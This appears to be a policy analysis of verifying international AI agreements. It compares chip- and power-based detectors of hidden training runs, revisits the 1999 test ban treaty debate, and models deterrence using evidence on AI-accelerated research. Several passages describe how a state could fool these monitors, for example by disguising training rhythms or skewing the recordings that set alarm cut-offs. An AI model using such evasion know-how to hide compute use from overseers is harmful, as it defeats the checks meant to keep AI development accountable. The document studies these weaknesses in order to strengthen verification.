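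| Study | What the verifier measures | Training caught without disguise | False alarms | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.9% | 3.1% | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 94–100%, depending on the model | Some; overall accuracy 97% | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | One in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of windows |
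| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 1% of windows | 27% of windows, 87% of runs within a day |

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected, and hiding also slows training or takes more compute. Gargiulo and Kulp's methods slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the models they measured. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, varying the work took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. But two of the studies used a single chip, another used simulated data, and none tested a state with years to prepare.

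The false alarm rates also look worse at scale. Kimpson's one alarm in 8.8 hours came from a single chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour, though the recordings are too short to give a reliable rate. For the data centre meter, a 1 per cent false alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at each site, or almost 600 a day across 200 sites.

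Combining the windows greatly reduces false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues used a test that adds up evidence over a day and has a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. Even if the verifier restarted it every morning, 200 sites would produce only about 73 false alarms a year. However, detection takes longer. Against the best disguise, the test caught 44 per cent of hidden runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day, which is still early in a 90-day run.

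These rates also depend on honest operators behaving as they do in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of routine AI work and a chip's power-management system can both produce a regular rhythm like that of training.

A verifier can also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Two honest runs can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and add them up in different orders. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both sides the same random seed, so that more than 98 per cent of the words or word fragments match. They set the cut-off for flagging a run by measuring how much honest runs differ. Their method could distinguish a model from a compressed version with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 words or fragments. But a small change in the model's settings was harder to detect when the verifier had to allow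 for two types of chip. They describe faulty settings, compressed models and simulated bugs, which are easier to catch than a violation that a state has designed to evade the test.

Training is harder to repeat, since two honest runs with different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore checks short stretches from a recorded starting state and whether the run as a whole looks genuine. According to Scher and Thiergart, re-running work would also require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets. Taps on the cables between chips are less developed. Baker and colleagues list both the design of the taps and the analysis of the data they collect as open research problems, and give no error rates.

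### From an alarm to a finding

Since most alarms may be false, the verifier needs a series of responses that become more severe as the evidence gets stronger. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier investigates the site, company or staff involved more closely, for example by checking more chips or interviewing more people. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant measure its whole inventory again. Remeasuring is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

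The next step is deeper access. To protect trade secrets, a routine check might reveal only whether the operator has complied. In a serious case, the two sides could let the check reveal more, then allow more of the operator's own staff to examine its declarations, and eventually let the verifier read the code. In an emergency, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the prover turns off some or all of its declared AI clusters. If the evidence remains ambiguous, the other parties could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability.

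In the earlier example, 18 of the 67 flagged sites were in violation. If inspectors apply a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 87 per cent of the sites that fail both will be violators. After a third test the figure is 99 per cent. But each test also misses some violators, so only 73 per cent of them will fail all three. For the tests' mistakes to be independent, the tests must rely on different kinds of evidence, as with repeated inspections.

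The steps also take time, and a hidden training run may finish while officials exchange letters. A pause prevents this by stopping training during the investigation, but it works only at declared data centres, not secret ones. Pauses might even be practical in routine cases. If each of the 24 false alarms a year shut one data centre for a week, the 200 sites would lose about 0.2 per cent of their operating time. However, Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases because a single shutdown can be very expensive for the company.

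Parties to an agreement need a forum where they can ask each other for clarification. The SALT agreements created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet diplomats, officers and technical experts met in private at least twice a year. Krass writes that its members were supposed to assume that the treaty would continue and to treat apparent violations as problems to solve. They also clarified rules to keep the same disputes from recurring. Krass thought the commission had worked well in the 1970s, but Dewey disagreed.

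Krass saw good reasons for secrecy. If a junior official has broken the rules without permission, a public accusation will make the government defend that person instead of quietly correcting the mistake. But private talks fail if one side can't reveal its evidence. When the United States complained that Soviet missiles were sending test data in code, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data it needed. The Americans were reluctant to answer because answering would have shown what they could intercept. An AI commission could avoid some of this problem by examining recordings from instruments that both sides had approved, but it would still face it with tips from spies. It would also have to meet far more often, since a 90-day training run could start and finish between two meetings.

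### Hiding among tolerated ambiguities

A patient cheat could exploit this tolerance. Krass quotes critics of SALT who accused Moscow of choosing violations that "create just enough ambiguity" for an American administration to explain them away. He replied that these critics assumed detection would deter nobody, and that better monitoring could therefore never satisfy them. This is a fair criticism of their argument, but it doesn't show that the tactic would fail.

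Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms at each data centre so that the verifier can ignore them, but they note that an operator who knows the list could make its training match one. In their test, the detector set its cut-off from 340 recordings of declared work. Adding 18 recordings of training raised the cut-off enough to hide the most difficult kind of secret training completely, without causing any extra alarms. Kimpson and colleagues recommend that the verifier supervise the recordings used to set the cut-off, then test the detector on known training that closely resembles the declared work.

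Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to counter this tactic. Suppose a cheat splits a violation worth G into ten parts, each worth 0.1G and too ambiguous to prove. If the other side ignores ambiguous cases, the cheat gains G without risk. If every unresolved case carries a penalty of 0.15G, the cheat loses 0.05G on each part. But an honest government with two unresolved cases a year would also lose 0.3G a year, so it has to value the agreement at more than that. Both governments would need to keep innocent ambiguous cases rare, or exempt a small number of cases from the penalty.

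The verifier can also compare the total number of alarms with the number it expects. If it expects 24 false alarms a year and they occur independently, the chance of 40 or more is only about one in 600. Cheating that added 16 alarms to the expected 24 would therefore stand out, even if each alarm had a plausible excuse. Six extra alarms would not stand out, because honest operators would produce 30 or more about one year in eight. Whether those six matter depends on how much computing each could conceal.

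## How verification objections helped defeat the test ban treaty in 1999

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, the first time it had voted down a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles. Opponents argued that other countries could set off small nuclear explosions without being detected. Supporters admitted this, but said that explosions so small did not matter. The senators were therefore voting partly on whether the monitoring was good enough, although they also had several other reasons.

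### A ban with no lower limit

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. The treaties of 1963 and 1974 had allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. *Nuclear Weapons* (Medalia, 2001), a brief for Congress, explains that "subcritical" experiments remain legal. In these, scientists blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States carried out 13 between 1997 and 2000 in tunnels under its Nevada test site, and Russia carried out its own at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. According to the Federation of American Scientists, such experiments use much of the same equipment as past nuclear tests, so it is hard to tell from satellite images which of the two a country is preparing.

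The treaty set up an International Monitoring System with 321 planned stations. The stations record tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. A country that suspected a test could also request an on-site inspection, but only once the treaty was in force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. The system's advertised threshold for identifying an explosion was 1 kiloton, according to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*. That is about a fifteenth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

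### How a test might escape detection

Six days before the vote, the Heritage Foundation published *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999), which called the ban unverifiable because seismometers can easily miss very small explosions. Spring noted that earlier administrations had tried to negotiate treaties that allowed tests too small to verify. The paper also warned that officials might take a lack of evidence of cheating as proof that nobody had cheated. Even a proven violation might go unpunished, because enforcement would fall to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

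Jesse Helms, who had led the opposition to the INF Treaty, now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He told its hearing on 7 October that four former directors of central intelligence opposed the test ban treaty, including two who had served under President Clinton. Senator Joseph Biden responded with a list of supporters that included Paul Nitze and another former director, Stansfield Turner. The committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) includes both lists.

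Biden's list also included Paul Robinson, who ran Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. But Robinson's testimony helped the opponents. He told the Senate that if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection, "we will be at an intolerable disadvantage".

A country might hide a larger test by "decoupling" it, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them less violently and produces weaker seismic waves than a bomb in a tight hole, which crushes the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, gives figures from a 2012 study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction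 in rock was a factor of 20 to 40. A 1-kiloton test in a rock cavity might therefore look like one of 25 to 50 tons. However, the volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the country would have to dig it, get rid of the rubble and keep the radioactive gases in without attracting attention.

The most damaging news for the treaty came ten days before the vote, when the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. According to Medalia's summary of the report, the agency could not reliably distinguish a very low-yield nuclear test from a conventional explosion or a natural tremor. The Post also cited a military intelligence assessment that Russia had been testing for 18 months to develop a small battlefield weapon.

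### The tremor of August 1997

The CIA had already made a mistake about Novaya Zemlya in August 1997. It knew that Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments there when, on 16 August, seismometers picked up a small tremor in the region, of magnitude 3.3 to 3.8. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion. American officials asked Russia whether it had secretly broken its pledge not to test. Russia denied it and demanded an apology.

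Seismologists soon had good evidence that the tremor did not come from the test site. Ringdal and colleagues (1997), at the Norwegian seismology centre NORSAR, placed it under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the site, with an estimated error of about 10 km. They could not determine its depth. Richards and Kim (1997) wrote in *Nature* that within days seismologists had located it in an area where it could only have been an earthquake.

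The American government was much slower to change its mind. The accusation reached the press on 28 August, and around then spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said the event had "explosive characteristics". According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's atomic energy minister called it "an ordinary earthquake" and said the experiments at the site produced no nuclear yield. In late September an American defence official still described the event as "unresolved".

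The following month a Washington Post article, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reported that nobody had found underwater blast sounds or signs of drilling. Some officials and scientists attributed the delay partly to distrust of Russia and partly to the reluctance of the CIA and senior policymakers to admit a mistake.

On 4 November the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the Russian experiments. The panel could not say for certain whether the tremor was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. Many seismologists were more confident that it was an earthquake. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, which compared recordings from two Arctic stations with those of past explosions, also found evidence of an earthquake.

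Both sides in the treaty debate cited the episode. Senator Jon Kyl, a leading opponent, argued that governments seldom want to pursue a treaty partner over a violation. Supporters pointed out that the monitoring system, though unfinished, had located an event equivalent to about 100 tons of TNT, a tenth of the system's advertised threshold, and had picked up an aftershock a tenth the size of that event.

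The supporters had the better argument about the instruments. Kyl's point does not fit the case well, because Washington accused Russia too quickly and then took more than two months to withdraw the charge. But the panel's uncertainty helped the opponents. If experts could not say whether a tremor of this size was an earthquake or an explosion, they might have struggled to identify one directly under the test site.

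### What supporters said about small tests

On 6 October, Clinton's Defense Secretary, William Cohen, and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that some small tests might go undetected but would not be militarily significant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. They applied the same criterion as Harold Brown and Nitze.

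Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups that supported the treaty, argued in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that a test with a yield below a few hundred tons can't properly show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon works. A 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, also judged that the very smallest tests would teach a country little about building a new type of weapon. A country that cheated with such small tests would therefore risk exposure for little gain.

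The 2012 National Academies study suggests that this was broadly right but a little too reassuring.

| Yield | What a country could use it for | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero ("hydronuclear") | Safety tests, fixing some problems in design software, checking some simple fission designs | Seismometers would miss it |
| Below 100 tons | Safety tests, developing simple low-yield fission weapons | Possible near well-studied sites, such as old test sites |
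| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improving implosion designs, checking some untested ones, proof-testing compact weapons | The worldwide system now identifies explosions above about 500 tons, unless the country disguises them |

In the last row, a test could be useful and still escape detection, especially if it was conducted in a cavity. Its usefulness would depend on the country testing. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 tests, so Russia probably had less to learn from another small one than a country new to testing would, although a test of a new battlefield weapon might be an exception.

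Supporters also argued that the treaty would make detection easier. Clinton said it would give the United States "new tools", meaning the monitoring stations and the right to request inspections. The United States paid about a quarter of the monitoring organisation's budget, and the head of the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programme called this "buying into a big system at 25 cents on the dollar".

Arlen Specter, one of four Republicans who voted for the treaty, accepted that monitoring would miss some low-yield tests. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1999), he asked his colleagues, "With or without the treaty, where are we better off?" This argument is strong on verification, because rejecting the treaty would not help anyone detect a Russian test. It is weaker if the treaty also harms the country that obeys it, as many opponents thought it would.

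### Warheads, party politics and a twelve-day timetable

The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was relying instead on inspections of its warheads, laboratory experiments and computer simulations, a programme that cost about $4.5 billion a year. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told senators that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without tests. The directors of the three weapons laboratories warned that the country was entering "uncharted waters". The next day they wrote that they were confident the programme would work if Congress fully supported it.

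Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire, whose speech is also in the Congressional Record (1999), listed verification among his three main objections but called the safety and reliability of American warheads "my most serious concern". He argued that if rivals could test in secret while American warheads became less reliable, the United States would gradually lose its lead. On this reasoning, undetected tests mattered largely because the United States would not be testing, so a senator who trusted the laboratories to keep warheads reliable without testing had much less reason to worry about verification.

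Clinton answered that the United States could withdraw from the treaty if it lost confidence in an essential warhead. Smith replied that by then it might be too late to catch up.

The treaty faced political trouble from the beginning. For two years, Helms refused to hold hearings until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to demand hearings, and in September one threatened to hold up the Senate's other business. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then offered a quick vote. The Democrats accepted on 1 October, partly because they feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until at least 2001.

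This left 12 days before the scheduled vote and three days of committee hearings that month, compared with 23 days of hearings for the INF Treaty. Biden said the Foreign Relations Committee's session was both its first and last hearing on the treaty. Smith replied that he had chaired hearings on these issues for five years, and that the Democrats had demanded a vote until they realised they would lose.

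By 12 October, 62 senators wanted to postpone the vote. But the Senate had fixed the timetable by unanimous consent, and a few conservatives refused to change it.

### How much verification counted

Verification probably did not decide the result on its own. According to Kimball, Kyl had persuaded 34 senators to vote no by 14 September, enough to block the treaty. That was almost three weeks before the Post's report about the CIA and before any of the October hearings, so the new evidence can't have convinced those senators. They may still have doubted that the treaty could be verified, since Lott had called it "unverifiable" in May 1998.

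The vote closely followed party lines. Forty-four of the 45 Democrats voted for the treaty and the other voted "present", while 50 of the 54 Republicans voted against it. Senators in both parties had access to the same witnesses, and Specter said that John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told him the record could support a vote either way.

More time would have helped the treaty's supporters, but perhaps not enough to win ratification. If all 45 Democrats were among the 62 senators who wanted a delay, so were 17 other senators, at most four of whom voted for the treaty. So at least 13 senators wanted a delay but voted no. Winning over 13 opponents would have raised the votes in favor to 61, six short of the 67 needed.

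Verification objections seem to have mattered most when combined with the worry about American warheads. They also gave senators a respectable reason for a vote that many had already decided on. Much of the debate fits Krass's view that disputes about verification were often really about military doctrine.

### Detection since the vote

The technical case for the treaty became stronger after the Senate rejected it. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the completed monitoring system could identify explosions in hard rock as small as about 100 tons across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. The committee judged that even by testing in cavities or using other evasion methods, no country could be confident of hiding an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons.

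The monitoring system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO (2026), the test-ban organisation that runs it. The first, in 2006, was probably smaller than 1 kiloton. But North Korea announced its tests, so detecting them is weaker evidence that the system would detect a test a government tried to hide.

The argument about much smaller explosions has continued. In March 2001 the New York Times reported that American intelligence experts were bitterly divided over whether Russia had been carrying out hydronuclear tests. According to Medalia, such a test can have a nuclear yield equivalent to a few pounds or even grams of TNT, so better seismology was unlikely to settle the matter.

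China became the main target of these accusations in 2026. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused it of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to conceal its testing. China called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

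The CTBTO replied the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500 tons at which it can identify an explosion. It could not confidently say what had caused them. NORSAR found that features of one signal fit an explosion but also fit some earthquakes, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the possibilities: a test hidden below the system's threshold, a test that the analysts missed, or no test at all.

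The claim about decoupling is especially hard to check. A 300-ton explosion in a rock cavity might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. If the American account is right, the signal would therefore be faint, but a small earthquake would also produce a faint signal. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

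An inspection soon after the event might have helped, but the treaty has never come into force. Nine countries that must ratify it first have not done so, including the United States and China. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball blames the present uncertainty on the treaty not being in force and proposes voluntary measures to show that activity at the old test sites is legal. In October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

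The United States lost less monitoring after the Senate's vote than the treaty's supporters had feared, because countries kept building the monitoring stations. By February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories were operating. The United States did lose a chance at on-site inspections, though its ratification alone would not have brought them about.

### A total ban or a threshold

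Spring and Kimball judged the same monitoring system by different standards. Spring asked whether it could detect every nuclear explosion, since the treaty forbade them all. No total ban can meet that standard, because an opponent can always describe a violation too small for the instruments to detect. Kimball asked whether the system could detect the tests that would matter. But the treaty doesn't specify a yield that monitors must be able to detect, so its supporters were open to the same suspicion as the officials who had defended START.

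A ban on tests above, say, 1 kiloton would have avoided Spring's objection and let American scientists carry out small tests on their own warheads. After the vote, some commentators proposed changing the treaty to allow such tests. Kimball thought it naive to expect the 155 countries that had signed the treaty to reopen negotiations.

A threshold also requires measuring the size of each explosion. The geological error that made legal Soviet tests look almost three times their actual size would make a permitted 900-ton test look like 2.6 kilotons. Legal tests would also keep the test sites busy, making illegal tests easier to hide. Under a total ban, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, whatever its size.

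Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, objects that the treaty bans all nuclear explosions without defining them, so other countries may not share the American view that the permitted yield is zero.

AI agreements could face either problem. A limit on training compute would lead to arguments about how efficiently the chips ran and whether two runs count as one. A ban on a whole category of research would be open to Spring's objection, since a few people could always do some of it unnoticed. Negotiators could reduce the second problem by specifying how large a violation the verifier has to catch, separately from what the agreement forbids. This probably would not have saved the test ban treaty, because the treaty was 19 votes short and Smith's worry about American warheads would have remained.

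## Whether the stakes of AI demand a stricter standard

If one hidden violation of an AI agreement could settle the whole contest, the agreement's supporters could not say, as the test ban's supporters could, that the violations they might miss were too small to matter. A government that believed a single secret training run would put it permanently ahead of its rival would expect to gain far more from cheating than it could from violating a missile treaty. The rival might learn about the run only when it was too late to respond.

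The verifier needs a higher detection probability (p) when the gain from cheating (G) is larger, because deterrence requires p > G/(G + L). The table keeps the loss from discovery (L) fixed at 4.

| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

A harsher penalty could in theory lower these figures. But deterring a gain of 100 with a 20 per cent chance of detection would require a penalty of 400, a hundred times the one assumed here. It is hard to think of a penalty on that scale, short of war, that one great power could impose on another.

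The stakes of AI also remove a safeguard that the old American standard relied on. Harold Brown could tolerate some hidden Soviet weapons because the United States would always have enough left to retaliate. As Daley notes, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

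High stakes also make an honest government more nervous. Baker argues that weak verification tempts states to cheat before others do. Suppose each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will secretly win, and would lose as much as the winner gains. If the gain is 10, a government that complies loses 1 on average, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 71 to 79 per cent. If the gain is 100, a government that complies loses 10 on average, which is more than the penalty of 4 for being caught, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. This assumes that cheating would protect it from its rival, which may not be true, but it shows how fear could lead governments to break an agreement that neither wanted to break.

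### Hidden warheads in small arsenals

Paula DeSutter made a nuclear version of the same argument against New START, saying that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3 per cent to New START's limit, but 50 per cent to a limit of 100. If both sides had promised to have none, the cheat would be the only side with nuclear weapons.

Even at very low numbers of warheads, the verification standard depends on how well each side's forces could survive an attack, which percentages don't capture. If each side had 20 declared warheads, a government with 50 hidden ones could aim two at each of its rival's weapons and still have ten left, plus its declared 20. But if the rival kept its weapons on submarines that nobody could find, it could still retaliate, and the hidden warheads would matter much less.

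Krass argued that smaller arsenals do not necessarily need stricter verification. He thought large arsenals and deep suspicion had historically gone together, so governments would disarm only as they came to trust each other more. Their demands for verification would then not increase, and could well decrease. START gives his view some support, since the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted gaps in the monitoring largely because Russia no longer seemed to have much reason to cheat.

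Krass and DeSutter focused on different parts of the same calculation. The expected harm from undetected cheating is the chance that the other side tries it, times the chance that the verifier misses it, times the harm it would do. If disarmament makes a hidden warhead ten times as harmful, but the other side is only a tenth as likely to hide one, the verifier can miss the same share of violations as before. The danger is that relations may worsen again after the weapons are gone.

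Krass's argument is harder to apply to AI. In his account, the stakes of cheating rise because governments have already begun to trust each other and disarm, whereas with AI they rise because the technology is improving, whether or not relations between Washington and Beijing do. The two governments could therefore face a violation that is both very harmful and likely to be attempted.

### What could make the gain smaller

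A government planning to cheat would gain 100 only if its secret project worked, finished in time, and produced a result it could control. The government would have reason to doubt each of these.

The first doubt is whether the government could control its own system. Suppose it sees a one in five chance of losing control, and considers this as bad as success would be good. Its average gain falls from 100 to 60 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), but the detection probability needed falls only from 96 to 94 per cent. At a 45 per cent chance of losing control, the gain is 10 and the detection probability needed is 71 per cent. At 50 per cent, the gain is zero and the government has no reason to cheat, even with no chance of being detected.

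If losing control of the AI would be ten times as bad as success would be good, a 9 per cent chance of losing control is almost enough to remove the temptation to cheat. This could be a powerful restraint, but only on leaders who believe in the danger. A leader who trusts the project's engineers to keep control will still want to cheat.

The gain may also be uncertain because nobody knows whether a given run will produce anything decisive. If there is a one in ten chance that it will, and the cheat otherwise gains nothing, the average gain is 10. At one in a hundred, the average gain is 1, and a 20 per cent chance of detection is again enough to deter cheating. However, deterrence depends on the cheat's own estimate of the odds, and an official who wants approval for a secret programme will probably put them higher than one in a hundred.

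Secrecy can also slow a project down, because the developer has to hide its chips, can't recruit openly and may have to avoid suppliers who would reveal the project. If the project has only a one in five chance of finishing before rivals can catch up or protect themselves, the average gain is 20, and deterrence requires an 83 per cent chance of detection. A slow project also gives the verifier more time. A verifier with an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the project every three months also has about an 83 per cent chance of finding it over two years (1 − 0.8^8), but only a 20 per cent chance if the project takes 90 days.

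| What the cheat expects | Average gain | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and lasting superiority | 100 | 96% |
| One in five chance of losing control, as bad as success is good | 60 | 94% |
| One in five chance of finishing in time | 20 | 83% |
| One in ten chance that the run is decisive | 10 | 71% |
| One in ten chance that it is decisive, and one in five of finishing in time | 2 | 33% |

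The last row shows that doubts which each raise the required detection probability only a little can raise it a lot when combined. The standard is also sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure. Two analysts who agree about the sensors could set it at 33 or 96 per cent, depending on what they think a hidden project could achieve.

### The risk without an agreement

Even if a verifier can't reach 96 per cent, its government may be better off with the agreement, because without it a rival can pursue the same advantage openly.

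Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead in an open race and, under an agreement, a 30 per cent chance of gaining one by cheating if nobody stopped it. The agreement reduces the danger if the verifier stops more than two-thirds of such attempts, because stopping exactly two-thirds would leave a 10 per cent chance, the same as in the open race. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this comparison, since losing to a secret project would be as bad as losing to an open one. High stakes therefore don't by themselves make a weakly verified agreement worse than no agreement.

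One weakness of this reply is that an agreement that restrains the honest side may make it easier for a cheat to win, as Senator Smith feared about nuclear testing. That could be why the chance in this example is 30 per cent under the agreement and only 10 per cent without it. A government that is already ahead would also need stricter verification. If it thinks its rival has only a 2 per cent chance of winning an open race, the verifier would have to stop about 93 per cent of attempts to cheat before the agreement made it safer.

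A very strict standard could also prevent an agreement. Daley describes a loop in which each side fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides. The other side then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first side more worried about spying. Records of a country's chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers. Better analysis both eases and worsens this problem, because the tools that find a prohibited run can also extract more secrets from the records. If the target rises from 70 to 96 per cent, the verifier could therefore lose the cooperation it needs to reach even 70.

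In 2023, Baker thought governments would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they considered AI security a fairly low priority. He thought they could become more willing as the risks became more pressing.

### Whether small leads grow

The case for a gain of 100 depends largely on whether a small lead in AI turns into a large one. It could if AI systems help build their successors, since the developer with the best system would then improve fastest. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this help is becoming important, but not yet that it is moving the leader further ahead of other developers.

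The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American developer. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

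The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It gives a rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

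Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If a team with eleven weeks of access and the company's cooperation can only narrow the acceleration to between 1.3 and 3, a rival government trying to verify an agreement will know far less about whether a lead is growing.

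Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress might be more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If both used to contribute equally and compute is still growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more experiments takes nine times as much labour (3²).

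Cotra puts the extra labour at four to nine times, or about ten once she allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally put their speed-up at about twelve times. If better models keep increasing this figure, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the main reason for doubt also comes from Cotra's model, in which the labour gain has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

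METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so none of this measures Anthropic's lead over other developers. A lead grows only if the others don't speed up as well. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and both companies gain one point a month. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year it will be 15 points ahead, or 15 months at the follower's speed. If the follower also doubles its pace three months after the leader does, it will remain three months behind, though the gap will have widened from three points to six because both will then be gaining two points a month. The lead is decisive only if the leader can do something decisive in those three months.

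A secret project would also struggle to copy what Anthropic is doing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A government with 1,000 hidden chips could run far fewer AI researchers than a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. But if the agreement had stopped everyone else's research, even a slow hidden project would gain on the others every month.

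In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that humans remained involved even though AI was automating some of the work. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI automatically speeds up progress. It doesn't show that Anthropic's acceleration wasn't real, because the companies may use AI differently, and Google was assessing itself.

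Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then seemed to suggest the opposite. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help has mostly offset the growing difficulty of research, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The situation may also have changed since October. But an interview about faster product launches is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and the article describes self-improvement loosely enough to include AI that helps engineers fix bugs.

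The gaps between public models in 2025 were too small to suggest that leads were growing quickly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was close to the state of the art that August, and testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If leads compounded quickly, companies that were behind should have found it much harder to keep up. But METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, so these comparisons may be out of date.

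They also leave out models that companies keep internal. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, and that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. A country that keeps up with published models might still fall behind a secret project whose work it could not study or copy.

This evidence makes it reasonable for negotiators to consider a gain well above 1, particularly under a pause, when a cheat would face no open competition. It doesn't justify treating a gain of 100 as certain. The evidence could also become outdated quickly, since METR and Google, in assessments made only weeks apart, already disagree about whether AI research is accelerating.

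### Whether riskier weapons had stricter verification

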